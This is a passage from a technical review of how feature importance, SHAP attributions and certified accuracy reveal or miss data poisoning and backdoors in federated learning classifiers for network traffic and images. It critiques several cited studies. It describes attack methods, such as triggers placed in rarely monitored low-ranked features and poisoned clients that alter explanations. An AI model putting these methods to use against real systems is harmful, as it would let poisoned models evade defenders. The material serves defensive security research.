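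- Given duration, the best estimate of packets is 0.6 × duration. This explains 0.36 of the variance and leaves 0.64, so the importance is 1.28.
- Given bytes and duration, the best estimate is 0.8 × bytes + 0.2 × duration. This leaves only 0.16, so the importance is 0.32.

| Feature | Permutation importance | Importance relative to duration | Conditional importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
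| Bytes | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| Duration | 2.00 | – | 1.26 |

The model gives all three features the same weight, so their permutation importance is equal. Duration has by far the highest conditional importance because it is the hardest to predict from the other two. Its importance share is 33% in the first column and 65% in the last, so a published share means little unless the paper states which measure it used.

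The model uses packets and bytes more than their low conditional values suggest. Shuffling the two features together, so that each pair of values stays intact, raises the error by 7.60. Hooker and Mentch point out that a tester can't calculate joint importance from the values for single features.

### What a zero or non-zero value means

If the relative importance of a feature is not zero, König and colleagues prove that the model's prediction changes with that feature while the others stay fixed. They also prove that at least one of these statements about the data is true:

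- The feature contains information about the correct answer beyond what $G$ provides.
- The feature is related to the model's remaining features, even among examples with the same values for $G$ and the same correct answer.

Conditional importance conditions on all the other features, so a non-zero value shows that the feature adds information about the answer. A non-zero permutation importance doesn't show this. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts $x_1 - x_2$, where the two features are always identical and have nothing to do with the outcome. The prediction is always zero and the squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to 3, so this useless feature has a permutation importance of 2. Its conditional importance is zero, because $x_2$ determines $x_1$ exactly.

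If adding a variable to $G$ changes a feature's importance, the feature and the variable must be related in a way that the original $G$ doesn't account for. In the risk model, adding duration to $G$ lowered the importance of packets from 2.00 to 1.28, because longer flows tend to have more packets.

We can conclude far less from a zero. If a model does not use a feature, that feature has zero importance for every choice of $G$, however informative it is. Ewald and colleagues show that a zero rules out a link between the feature and the answer if the model is ideal for a particular loss and the features meet certain independence conditions. We cannot assume that a model that may have been poisoned is ideal, so in robustness tests these values are better evidence about the model than about the data.

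The set $G$ can include variables that the model never used. König and colleagues simulated a hidden variable that influenced the outcome and two of a model's three features. One of those two features had no other link with the outcome, but the model gave it a weight of 0.67. Its importance relative to the hidden variable was zero. The other feature's importance fell but remained positive. The third feature had no link with the hidden variable and kept its full importance.

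### Inputs the model has never seen

Hooker and Mentch object that shuffling correlated features creates impossible examples. In a medical model that uses sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column would produce as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The training data had no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate, and the measured importance partly reflects how it extrapolates.

They tested this on simulated data with ten features of known weight, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Linear regression ranked the features correctly. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. In a related test, more data reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it at 5,000 examples when the correlation was strong.

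Linear models can fail too. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two nearly identical features had no link with the outcome, but the fitted model included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. The two parts cancel on real data, but not after one feature is shuffled. By the formula above, each feature would get an importance of about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26, which is 25 times the model's entire test error. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) shows that the permutation importance of an irrelevant but correlated feature generally doesn't shrink to zero as the test set grows, because the errors in the fitted model remain.

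The usual remedy is to resample the feature conditionally on the others. Chamma and colleagues describe one method, which predicts the feature from all the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. Suppose a flow in the risk model has 2.0 for packets, 2.0 for bytes and 1.0 for duration. The predicted value for packets is 1.8, so the error is 0.2. If the flow receives another flow's error of −0.3, its new value for packets is 1.5, which is still plausible. Plain shuffling could have changed the value to −1.5, producing a flow with many bytes and very few packets.

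Conditional importance worked well in the simulation by Burk and colleagues. For the random forest, the irrelevant feature $x_2$ had a permutation importance of 0.152 but a conditional importance of 0.0036, too small to distinguish from zero.

The tester also has to model how each feature depends on the others. The xplainfi package offers several methods for this. One that assumes normal distributions is fast but handles only numbers, while one based on random forests also handles categories but needs more time and memory. A poor choice can distort the result. On bicycle-rental data, xplainfi and a similar Python package, fippy, gave different conditional importance to the year and to whether it was a working day. Burk and colleagues think this was probably because both packages applied slightly different versions of the normal-distribution method to categories coded as numbers.

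Another remedy is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the errors. In federated learning, this takes a full training run for each feature, and the result describes a new model instead of the one under test. The result can also be less sensitive to model faults. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that small errors in a model affect conditional importance in proportion to their size, but retraining-based importance only in proportion to the square of their size. This helps when studying the data, but not when looking for faults in one particular model.

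Unrealistic inputs can be useful in a security test because an attacker may send some. König and colleagues note that a smaller $G$ tests the model on more unusual combinations of feature values and so reveals more about how it works, which they consider highly desirable for safety. A tester can therefore report both permutation and conditional importance, and treat a large gap between them as a sign that features are related.

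### Shapley values

Many federated learning papers use SHAP, a method that explains single predictions. *XAI FL-IDS* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, describes SHAP as starting from a baseline value and adding a contribution for each feature to reach the model's prediction. Researchers often average the sizes of these contributions over many examples to rank the features. *SHERPA* (2025) uses SHAP contributions to look for clients that poison the model.

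SHAP values describe the prediction and don't depend on the correct answer, so a feature can score highly even if it makes the model less accurate. A related method, SAGE, divides the model's performance among the features instead. It averages the improvement from adding a feature over all possible sets of the other features, whereas relative feature importance uses one chosen set. An exact calculation evaluates $2^p$ sets for $p$ features, which is 32 for five features but over a trillion for forty, so programs usually sample some of them.

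### Comparing two profiles

A list of importance values for all features is an importance profile. To judge whether an attack or a defence changed a model, a tester compares its profile with one from a baseline run. There are several ways to do this:

- The share difference is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which is the total share that moved from some features to others.
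- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the features. If $d_j$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and there are no ties, it is $1 - 6\sum_j d_j^2 / (p(p^2-1))$, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.
- Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ most important features that both profiles have in common.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far both profiles are from their average. It runs from 0 for identical profiles to 0.69 for profiles with no important feature in common.

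Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) use the last two in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*.

Suppose honest clients train the invented traffic classifier again with a different seed. In the new model, the share for bytes rises from 20% to 32% and the share for packets falls from 30% to 18%. In another run, the flag field's share rises from 0% to 4% and all other shares shrink in proportion. The table compares each run with the original profile.

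| Change | Rank correlation | Top-two overlap | Share difference | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets and bytes trade places | 0.90 | 50% | 12 points | 0.015 |
| Flag field rises to 4% | 1.00 | 100% | 4 points | 0.014 |

The change between packets and bytes is probably harmless, because the two features contain nearly the same information. The new dependence on the flag field is more suspicious, but it is not the larger change on any of the four measures, and two do not detect it at all. Testers should therefore also compare the profiles feature by feature. Shuffling packets and bytes as a group would remove much of the harmless variation.

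Comparisons also need intervals. Suppose that five shuffles of packets add 58, 63, 60, 57 and 62 errors on 1,000 test flows. The mean is 60 and its standard error is 1.1 errors, or 0.11 points. This standard error covers only the randomness of shuffling. If a typical shuffle causes 70 new errors and corrects 10, the standard error from the limited number of test flows is about √80 / 1,000, or 0.9 points, which is eight times as large.

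Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the training method. Measuring the latter requires training several models, which usually share some training data, so an ordinary interval is too narrow and needs a correction. Correlated features remain a problem even with the correction. In their simulation, the interval for the permutation importance of $x_2$ in the second tree-based model ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017, which excludes zero although $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

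When a tester checks many features, some will also appear to change by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, about two of 40 unchanged features will appear to have changed, so the test needs a stricter threshold.

### Tables, pixels and words

These measures suit tables because a column has the same meaning in every row. The duration column always holds a duration, so its importance reflects how the model uses duration in general. In photographs, a pixel in a fixed position may show an ear in one and grass in the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be nearly the same, so a model can usually predict a single pixel from the others. That pixel's conditional importance will then be close to zero, even if the model being measured relies heavily on that part of the picture. The seventh word of a sentence has no fixed meaning either, and replacing it with the seventh word of another sentence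 often produces nonsense.

It helps to group features, for example by shuffling whole regions of an image or tracking topics instead of word positions, but the result then depends on the choice of groups. Wasif and colleagues convert the explanations for images, text and tables into groups that all clients share. With digit images, each client still reports the top 128 of 784 groups for each digit, and two random selections of that size would share 16% of their groups on average.

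### Whose data to use

A feature's importance depends on the test data as well as the model. If all flows in a test set use the same port, shuffling the port changes nothing, so its importance is zero even for a model that relies on the port in other data. Since the server has no access to the clients' data, it must either use its own data set or have the clients measure importance.

A test set held at the server gives results that clients can't falsify and allows a fair comparison between models, but it may differ from the clients' data. *XAI-SOH-FL* (2026), another study of intrusion detection, warns that importance values from the global model may not reflect the data at individual clients. *XAI FL-IDS* calculates SHAP values both on each client's data and on a test set at the server.

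Feature importance can differ widely between clients. In *FedNAMs* (2025), one client's model predicted a sharp rise in heart-disease risk with higher resting blood pressure, while another's showed hardly any effect. An unusual feature importance profile is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

Averaging the clients' reports doesn't reproduce the result for pooled data either, because each client can shuffle a feature only among its own examples. If all clients test the same global model and the server weights their results by the number of examples, the average is the feature's importance relative to the client, with the client's identity as the set $G$. Suppose one company in the invented example sends all its traffic through one port and another sends all its traffic through a different port. Both would report zero importance for the port. Shuffling the pooled flows would move ports between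 the companies and could cause many errors.

Shared importance scores can also reveal private information. In *PA-CFL* (2025), a system for sales forecasting, clients add random noise to their scores before sharing them. The noise protects individual records, but it can hide small changes in importance.

Malicious clients can send false reports. Wasif and colleagues tested this on digit images with evenly divided data. Their system takes the median of the clients' reports for each group of features. The false reports changed 12% of the top 128 groups under their system and 23% under the alternatives. With heterogeneous data, the figures were 16% and 23% to 25%. The system also uses secure aggregation, but a server can't calculate a median from only the sum of the reports. A real deployment would therefore need additional cryptography or have to let the server see each report.

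## What feature importance shows of a poisoned model

The stalled traffic classifier labels every flow as normal, so shuffling a feature's values can't change its predictions, and every feature has a permutation importance of zero. Each feature's share of the total importance is undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. A tester who measures error from the model's probabilities may still get small positive importances, since shuffling can move a probability from 0.90 to 0.85 without changing the label.

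Feature importance is more misleading when a model is close to a stall. Suppose another invented version recognises only a few scans. Shuffling the port adds two errors on average, shuffling the packets adds one, and shuffling the other features has no effect. The shares are 67% and 33%, which make the port look clearly more important. But if a typical shuffle of the port makes three right answers wrong and corrects one, the standard error of the two added errors is about √4, or 2, so another sample of traffic could easily reverse the order.

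Negative values make this worse. If shuffling the duration happened to remove two errors, the total would be 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 error, and the port's share would be 200%. The problem is visible in the unscaled total, which is 0.3 points or less here and 20 points for the clean version, so the shares are useful only alongside that total.

Feature importance also adds little for the label-flipped version, because the loss of importance mostly repeats what the confusion matrix already shows. This version gets only 8 of the 50 break-ins right, and shuffling a feature can at most make those 8 wrong. On break-ins alone, the highest importance a feature can have is therefore 16 points, compared with a maximum of 88 for the clean version.

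### The flag field in the backdoored model

In the backdoored version, the flag field is the obvious feature to check. For simplicity, an attack counts as detected if the model labels it as any kind of attack, so a scan labelled as a break-in is still correct. The model detects 184 of the 200 unmarked attack flows (92%) and 12 of the 200 marked ones (6%).

If the flag field holds the same ordinary value in all 1,000 clean test flows, its importance is zero.

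The tester might then write the trigger into a random half of the 200 attack flows. The model gets about 92 of the 100 unmarked flows right and 6 of the 100 marked ones, or 98 in total. Shuffling the flag field reassigns the 100 trigger values at random. This still leaves 100 marked and 100 unmarked flows, so the model again gets 98 right on average. The importance is again zero, although the backdoor works on 94% of marked flows.

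The shuffle changes the model's predictions. On average, 50 flows lose the trigger and 50 others gain it. If the trigger never helps the model detect an attack, 43 flows in the first group change from missed to detected and 43 in the second change from detected to missed. These 86 changes cancel out in the error count.

They stop cancelling if the tester uses the attacker's labels, which call marked flows normal and unmarked ones attacks. The model agrees with 94 + 92 = 186 of these 200 labels, or 93%. After the shuffle, the trigger no longer matches the labels and agreement falls to 50%, so the importance is 43 points. If a share $q$ of the attack flows carries the trigger, and the model detects a share $r_0$ of unmarked and $r_1$ of marked attacks, this importance is

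$$2q(1-q)(r_0 - r_1)$$

With $q = 0.5$ it is 43 points. With one marked flow in a hundred it is only 1.7 points.

Real traffic might contain the trigger only in attacks. Suppose half of the attacks in the full test set carry it, none of the normal flows do, and the trigger doesn't change how the model classifies normal flows. Shuffling the flag field moves most of the trigger values to normal flows, and the model then detects about 167 attacks instead of 98, so the field's importance is negative.

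| Test flows | Labels | Right before shuffling | Right after | Importance of flag field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flows, none marked | True | 963 | 963 | 0 |
| 200 attacks, half marked | True | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 200 attacks, half marked | Attacker's | 186 | 100 | 43 points |
| 1,000 flows, half of the attacks marked | True | 877 | 946 | −6.9 points |

The model is the same in every row, but its importance profile depends on whether the reference data contain the trigger and on whose labels the tester uses. A clearly negative value matters because it means the model would do better without the feature. A tester who rounds negative values up to zero would miss this.

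Counting changed answers gives the same result under either set of labels. In the second and third rows, 86 of 200 answers (43%) change. The data still have to contain the trigger, though, and a tester who already knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate directly.

If the trigger is unknown, random values rarely match it. With 256 possible flag values, a random draw for each of the 200 attack flows would give the trigger value to fewer than one flow on average. The exhaustive trigger search works much better, at least for a trigger in a single field. At the trigger value, 172 of the 200 answers would change.

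SHAP has the same limitation, because it assigns a contribution of zero to any field that has the same value in the flow and in the baseline data. The flag field would stand out only if the examples being explained or the baseline included a marked flow.

### Judging clients by their attributions

*SHERPA* applies SHAP to each client's model instead of the global one. The server uses a small reference set to calculate how much each feature contributes to each class. A clustering algorithm then groups similar sets of contributions, called attributions. If all clients are honest, each group should contain attributions for only one class. When a group mixes classes, each attribution in it adds a point to its client's suspicion score. The server excludes clients with above-average scores and, among the rest, gives less weight to those with higher scores.

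The main experiments used 20 clients, ten of which trained on random labels.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with SHERPA | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 87.5% | 76.9% | 87.3% | 0% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 71.4% | 66.6% | 70.8% | 6% | 8% |
| NSL-KDD traffic | 95.7% | 93.8% | 95.3% | 24.4% | 2% |
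| 5G-NIDD traffic | 99.4% | 92.6% | 98.9% | 16.4% | 14% |

The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy on all four data sets. On NSL-KDD, where little accuracy had been lost, the defence gained 1.5 points but flagged almost a quarter of the honest clients.

Detection depended heavily on the number of reference images. With one image, SHERPA flagged 15.4% of honest clients on MNIST, and with two it flagged 1.4%. In a task with two classes of face photographs, it judged 56% of clients correctly with one image and 94% with five. When there are two classes, one image gives only two attributions per client, so the clustering has little data. On MNIST, the calculation time rose from about half a second with one image to five seconds with ten.

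In a comparison on MNIST with half of the clients malicious, SHERPA classified every client correctly. Krum classified 55% correctly, FoolsGold 62%, and MOAT, an earlier defence that also uses SHAP, 43%. Using attributions therefore doesn't guarantee good detection, and the method of comparing them matters a great deal. The perfect score may slightly overstate SHERPA's accuracy, because the main experiments give 95% for the same data and share of malicious clients. With 80% of clients malicious, SHERPA still classified 98% correctly. It doesn't need an honest majority against this attack, because models trained on random labels produce attributions that mix classes regardless of how many clients are malicious.

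An attack that swaps two classes is a harder case. When three of ten clients swapped the labels of ones and sevens, their attributions for "one" fell among the honest clients' attributions for "seven", and vice versa. This pattern identifies the classes under attack. But the algorithm, as published, gives every client in a mixed group a point, so all ten would get the same score and the average couldn't separate attackers from honest clients. The scoring rule would first have to find the majority class in each group.

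The threshold is also a problem when no client is malicious, because some client always scores above the average unless all scores are equal. All the detection results above come from runs with malicious clients, so they don't show how many honest clients the defence would exclude in normal operation.

It would also be useful to compare SHAP with a simpler test that checks each client's model on a few correctly labelled reference images. A model trained on random labels will misclassify many ordinary images, so this test might expose it without SHAP. Attributions have the advantage of not needing labels for the reference images. Neither test is likely to catch a backdoor if the reference images lack the trigger, and the SHERPA experiments included only attacks on labels.

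A related defence ranks the model's parameters by importance. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2023) found that honest clients tend to have the same most and least important parameters, even when their data are heterogeneous. The ranking can help identify malicious updates, but it doesn't show which input features a model uses.

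### Which features an attacker chooses

Attackers can also use feature importance to choose which feature to corrupt. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, tested this on two network traffic datasets with ten clients, one of them malicious. They ranked the features by permutation importance in a random forest, and the malicious client corrupted the top feature in part of its training data. They conclude that this attack does more damage than label flipping and is harder to notice, because accuracy and attack success rate both stayed high.

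The numbers don't support this conclusion. With 1% of the client's data corrupted, accuracy on the CIC traffic was 96.42% and the attack success rate was 96.28%. The paper's attack success rate is not the share of inputs sent to a target class. For label flipping, it is the model's accuracy after all the test labels are reversed, which is about 100% minus the ordinary accuracy. For feature poisoning, the paper altered the top feature in the test flows and apparently measured accuracy again. A rate of 96.28% would then mean that the model still classified almost all the altered flows correctly, which is a sign of robustness.

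Some of the models may not have used any features at all:

- Without an attack, accuracy on the CIC traffic was 96.80%.
- With 3% of the malicious client's labels flipped, it was 96.80%.
- With 10% of them flipped, it was 3.20%.
- With its top feature corrupted in 25% of the data, it was 96.80%.

A two-class model that gives every flow the same label has one of two possible accuracies, which add up to 100%. These four results fit that pattern exactly if 96.80% of the test flows belong to one class. The three published attack success rates for these runs are each about 96.7% or 3.3%, which also add up to 100%. Without an attack, the clients' models had an average loss of 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives both classes equal probability.

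This would also explain why flipping labels seemed to have such erratic effects. With 1% of one client's labels flipped, about a thousandth of all the labels, accuracy fell to 4.28%. So few flipped labels are unlikely to do that much damage, but a barely trained model could switch by chance from always predicting one class to always predicting the other. Other runs had intermediate accuracies, so not every model predicted the same class every time. A confusion matrix for each run would show whether this explanation is right. If it is, the feature that mattered most to the random forest had no importance in several of the federated models.

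A backdoor can also work with low-ranked features as its trigger. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten oilfield sites, two of them malicious, that train a detector for 15 classes of network traffic. It kept the 80 features most correlated with the classes, and its test backdoor used the three lowest-ranked of these as the trigger.

Under FedAvg, the trained model classified 100% of triggered attack flows as normal. Its average F1 over the classes was 0.693, compared with 0.706 without an attack. The backdoor also had a 100% success rate under the study's own defence, which checks the length and direction of each update. The trimmed mean cut the rate to 5.4%.

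The ranking measures each feature's correlation with the classes, not its importance in the poisoned model, so the study doesn't show how the attack changed the importance profile. It does show the risk of monitoring only the most important features, since a top-ten list would leave out all three trigger features if they mattered little on clean data. A defender who compares profiles should include the features at the bottom, where a small absolute change can be a large relative one.

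### Explanations of poisoned image models

Researchers have looked for traces of poisoning in heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) found almost none in an early attempt, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. They trained a classifier of clothing pictures with ten clients, one of which made the global model misclassify one chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker.

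Bhagoji and colleagues then applied several explanation methods to a clean and a poisoned model. The two models' heatmaps looked nearly identical. The test image was one the attacker wanted misclassified, so the models presumably gave it different labels for what looked like the same reasons. They take the similarity as a sign that the explanation methods are fragile.

The evidence is thin because it consists of one picture judged by eye. The attack was also extremely narrow, and a model needs to change very little to get one sandal wrong. Sandals and sneakers are both recognisable by their outline, so a heatmap that highlights the outline could support either answer. A backdoor triggered by a white square in the corner might show up much more clearly in a heatmap of a picture with the square.

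Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. The explanations changed while the predictions hardly did. Their malicious clients trained on recoloured images with correct labels to move the heatmaps away from the relevant part of the image without changing the predictions. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds of FedAvg. A heatmap similarity of 1 means the heatmaps are identical, and the last column gives the overlap between their strongest regions.

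| Malicious clients | Unchanged predictions | Heatmap similarity | Overlap of strongest regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.2% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 98.7% | 0.63 | 66.3% |
| 30% | 98.1% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| 50% | 98.6% | 0.32 | 35.5% |

Robust aggregation rules helped only partly. In a separate comparison, the overlap was 41.3% with FedAvg and 57–59% with the trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust.

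According to the abstract, accuracy stayed above 96% on every data set, but the detailed results give the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, which ranged from 92% to 99%. This share doesn't measure accuracy, because an unchanged prediction can be wrong. Without an attack, the models were between 62% and 92% accurate after 50 rounds, depending on the data.

The perfect similarity in the first row is also a problem, because two separately trained clean models are unlikely to produce identical heatmaps. The row seems to compare a model with itself. Some of the fall from 1.00 to 0.63 may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. Such variation is a less likely explanation for the further fall to 0.32, because similarity drops as the share of malicious clients rises. The attack probably did change the explanations, but by less than the table suggests.

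Wasif and colleagues tested false reports in which malicious clients exaggerated the importance of one fixed group of features but kept their models accurate. A server that relies on such reports could suspect that a healthy model is poisoned.

Their own system has a different weakness as a test for poisoning. Each client trains a small model to imitate the main one, then explains the small model instead. The system then nudges these explanations towards a shared average, which makes them easier to compare but could also hide a real difference between an honest client's model and a poisoned one.

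### Innocent causes of a changed profile

Wasif and colleagues also measured how much importance profiles differ between honest clients. Their drift index is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each client's profile and a shared reference. The table shows the index without an attack, for explanations that clients calculate separately.

| Data | Evenly divided | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|
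| MNIST digits | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| AG News articles | 0.302 | 0.263 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| Adult income records | 0.003 | 0.059 |
| German credit records | 0.011 | 0.072 |

On MNIST, heterogeneous data raised the index by 0.090, while false reports from malicious clients raised it by only 0.005. The two tabular data sets, which are most like network traffic, also had much more drift with heterogeneous data. On the news articles, the clients disagreed strongly even when the data was evenly divided, and heterogeneity slightly reduced the index. A single alarm threshold for all data sets would therefore make no sense.

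The explanation method's settings also affect the index. In their own system, adding a little privacy noise to the clients' reports lowered the index from 0.133 to 0.082, and training the imitation models for four passes instead of one raised it from 0.084 to 0.116. Both changes are several times larger than the effect of the false reports, so a tester needs to keep these settings fixed when comparing runs.

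Retraining also changes a profile, even without an attack. In the invented traffic example, a new seed moved 12 points of importance from packets to bytes. Wasif and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with new seeds and divisions of the data. On heterogeneous MNIST data, the index had a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs, slightly more than the 0.005 that the false reports added. Chance alone could produce a difference this large between an attacked run and an unrelated clean run. Comparing explanations before and after the attack within the same run removes most of this variation.

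If a tester can't pair the runs, several clean ones can show the normal range of a feature's importance. If the suspect run were also clean, the chance that the feature's importance would be higher in it than in all $n$ clean runs would be $1/(n+1)$, assuming no ties. With five clean runs, that chance is one in six, so a higher value is weak evidence of poisoning. Reaching one in twenty takes 19 clean runs for a single feature chosen in advance. If the tester instead looks at all five traffic features and reports any that stands out, the chance could be five times as high, so the same standard would take 99 clean runs. Few researchers can do that many, so it is better to choose the suspicious feature beforehand.

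Changes in an honest client's data can even resemble a specific attack. A client with an unusual camera also trains on images with shifted colours, and its model may rely on different parts of the picture. In the traffic example, a software update at one company could put a new value in the flag field. If the company saw mostly normal traffic after the update, an honest model could learn to associate that value with normal traffic, and its profile might look like the backdoored model's. To tell the two models apart, the tester would have to write the value into attack flows and check whether the model still detects the attacks.

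None of the studies cited here reports overall accuracy, a confusion matrix and feature importance for the same poisoned runs, so they can't show whether feature importance would have revealed an attack that the other two measures missed, or how often it would have falsely indicated one. A study that tested this would need clean, label-flipped and backdoored runs with the same seeds, and would need to measure importance on test data with and without the trigger. Ideally, it would use tabular data.

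## How the test conditions change what a score means

A score from an attacked run applies to one attack under one set of conditions. A better attack using the same number of clients might do more damage, so the measured damage is a lower bound on the worst possible damage. Trying more attacks and keeping the worst result can raise this bound, but it can't rule out a stronger, untested attack.

A mathematical proof, called a certificate, can bound the damage from above. It covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including unknown ones. If $D(a)$ is the drop in accuracy under attack $a$, then apart from sampling error

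$$\max_{a\ \text{tried}} D(a) \;\le\; \max_{a\ \text{allowed}} D(a) \;\le\; D_{\text{certified}}$$

This holds only if all three terms refer to the same system, the same data and the same number of malicious clients.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy, $\text{CA}(m)$, is the share of the clean test set that a system is guaranteed to classify correctly no matter what the malicious clients do, as long as there are at most $m$ of them.

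Most such guarantees come from voting. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, describe a simple form. The server divides the clients into separate groups, each group trains its own model, and the models vote on every input. A malicious client can control at most the vote of its own group. At worst, that vote moves from the correct class to the runner-up, which shortens the correct class's lead by two. If $\Delta(x)$ is the lead when all clients are honest, and a tie counts as an error, then

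$$\text{CA}(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) > 2m]$$

Suppose enough companies join the invented traffic classifier to form 15 groups. If 11 models label a break-in correctly and 4 call it normal, the correct label leads by 7 votes. Three malicious clients could reduce the vote to 8 against 7, which is still correct, but a fourth could reverse the result. The table gives invented results for all 1,000 test flows.

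| Malicious clients | Normal flows guaranteed | Scans guaranteed | Break-ins guaranteed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 780 of 800 | 135 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 95.9% |
| 2 | 770 of 800 | 120 of 150 | 20 of 50 | 91.0% |
| 4 | 740 of 800 | 80 of 150 | 5 of 50 | 82.5% |

With two malicious clients, certified accuracy is still 91%, but the guarantee covers only 40% of break-ins. Certified accuracy is an average over the clean test set, so, like overall accuracy, it can hide damage to a rare class. It also doesn't cover flows that carry a trigger. To include them, the tester would have to count the votes on copies with the trigger added, which again requires knowing the trigger.

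In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) divided the MNIST digits evenly among 1,000 clients and trained 500 models with FedAvg, each on ten randomly chosen clients. With 20 malicious clients, the certified accuracy was 88%.

A client can belong to several groups here, so the proof counts how many groups contain at least one malicious client. Among all possible groups of ten, that share is

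$$1 - \binom{980}{10}\Big/\binom{1000}{10} \approx 18.4\%$$

In the worst case, all these models switch from the leading class to the runner-up, so an answer is safe only if its lead exceeds 36.7 points. A vote of 70% to 30% is safe because it would end at 51.6% to 48.4%, but a vote of 65% to 35% is not.

The guarantee disappears quickly as the number of malicious clients grows. With 67, more than half of the groups contain at least one, and even a unanimous vote is no longer guaranteed to hold. Many experiments assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which would be 200 clients here, far more than this certificate can cover. The guarantee would cover more malicious clients if the groups were smaller, but each model already learns from only 1% of the clients.

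The bound can also be pessimistic. Cao, Jia and Gong prove that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the models train. But real training may well limit the influence of one malicious client among ten, so the worst real attack could do much less damage than the certificate allows. There are far too many possible groups to train a model on each, so the 500 models are a sample, and the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

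Certified accuracy also depends on how clients are grouped. Nakada and colleagues point out that when the data is very heterogeneous, it can vary widely from one random grouping to the next. Their method, which puts clients with different kinds of data in the same group, tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping did.

The method sorts clients into groups by the updates they send at the start, and a malicious client can send a misleading one. If this changes which groups the honest clients join, one attacker affects several votes and the formula no longer applies. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only partly address the placement of attackers.

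### Easy data and weak attacks

Most papers on defences offer no certificate, so the strength of their evidence depends on the quality of their tests. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 of these papers and counted how often certain choices appeared in them.

| Choice | Approximate share of papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits as the only data | 30% |
| Data divided evenly among clients | 50% |
| FedSGD instead of the faster FedAvg | 40% |
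| Simple attacks, such as random noise or label flipping | 40% |
| A cross-device setting | 24% |
| Results for individual clients | 4% |

In one set of tests, 20% of clients were malicious, training used FedAvg, and the defence was the trimmed mean. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Testing only on MNIST would therefore have made the defence look almost perfect.

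Khan and colleagues call MNIST intrinsically robust, but the training method also affects how much an attack lowers accuracy. They cite an earlier study in which the same attack lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With FedAvg, they reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered this only to 96%. That is still a larger loss than the "less than 1%" they give elsewhere. They attribute the smaller drop under FedAvg to faster training, which leaves the attacker less time. They also chose the FedAvg settings carefully, so the algorithm may not account for the whole difference.

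Papers often describe their data only as "non-IID", which doesn't specify how the data differs between clients. Khan and colleagues divided pictures of clothing among clients in two common ways. One sorts the clients into groups, each with extra examples of one class, so clients in the same group have similar data. The other draws a separate mix of classes for each client from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. The table shows accuracy with the trimmed mean.

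| Division of the data | Heterogeneity | No attack | Under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Low | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| Groups | High | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Dirichlet | Low | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Dirichlet | High | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

The two highly heterogeneous systems performed about equally well without an attack, but one lost three times as much accuracy as the other under attack. When honest clients each have different data, their updates spread further apart and malicious updates are harder to notice. A stronger attack, which adjusts its updates to the data in each round, lowered the 59% accuracy to 51%.

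The choice of data also affects methods that repair a model after an attack. FedRecover, the repair method described earlier, came within 1 point of the attack-free accuracy on MNIST but fell 19 points short on CIFAR-10. In one test by Khan and colleagues, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while restarting training with the honest clients reached about 80% for the same amount of communication.

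### Generous conditions for attackers

Chen and colleagues found the opposite error, that idealised tests overstate the effect of attacks. In March 2026, they published TFLlib, a framework for repeating attacks under more realistic conditions. Their experiments use two image, two text and two tabular data sets. In each round, the server picks ten of 100 clients at random and combines their updates with plain FedAvg. Between 1% and 10% of the clients are malicious.

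In the ideal setting, clients have evenly divided data, equal devices and reliable connections, except that the handwriting data in FEMNIST are divided by writer. In the practical setting, the data are heterogeneous, slower devices train less, and some clients lose their connection before the server combines the updates.

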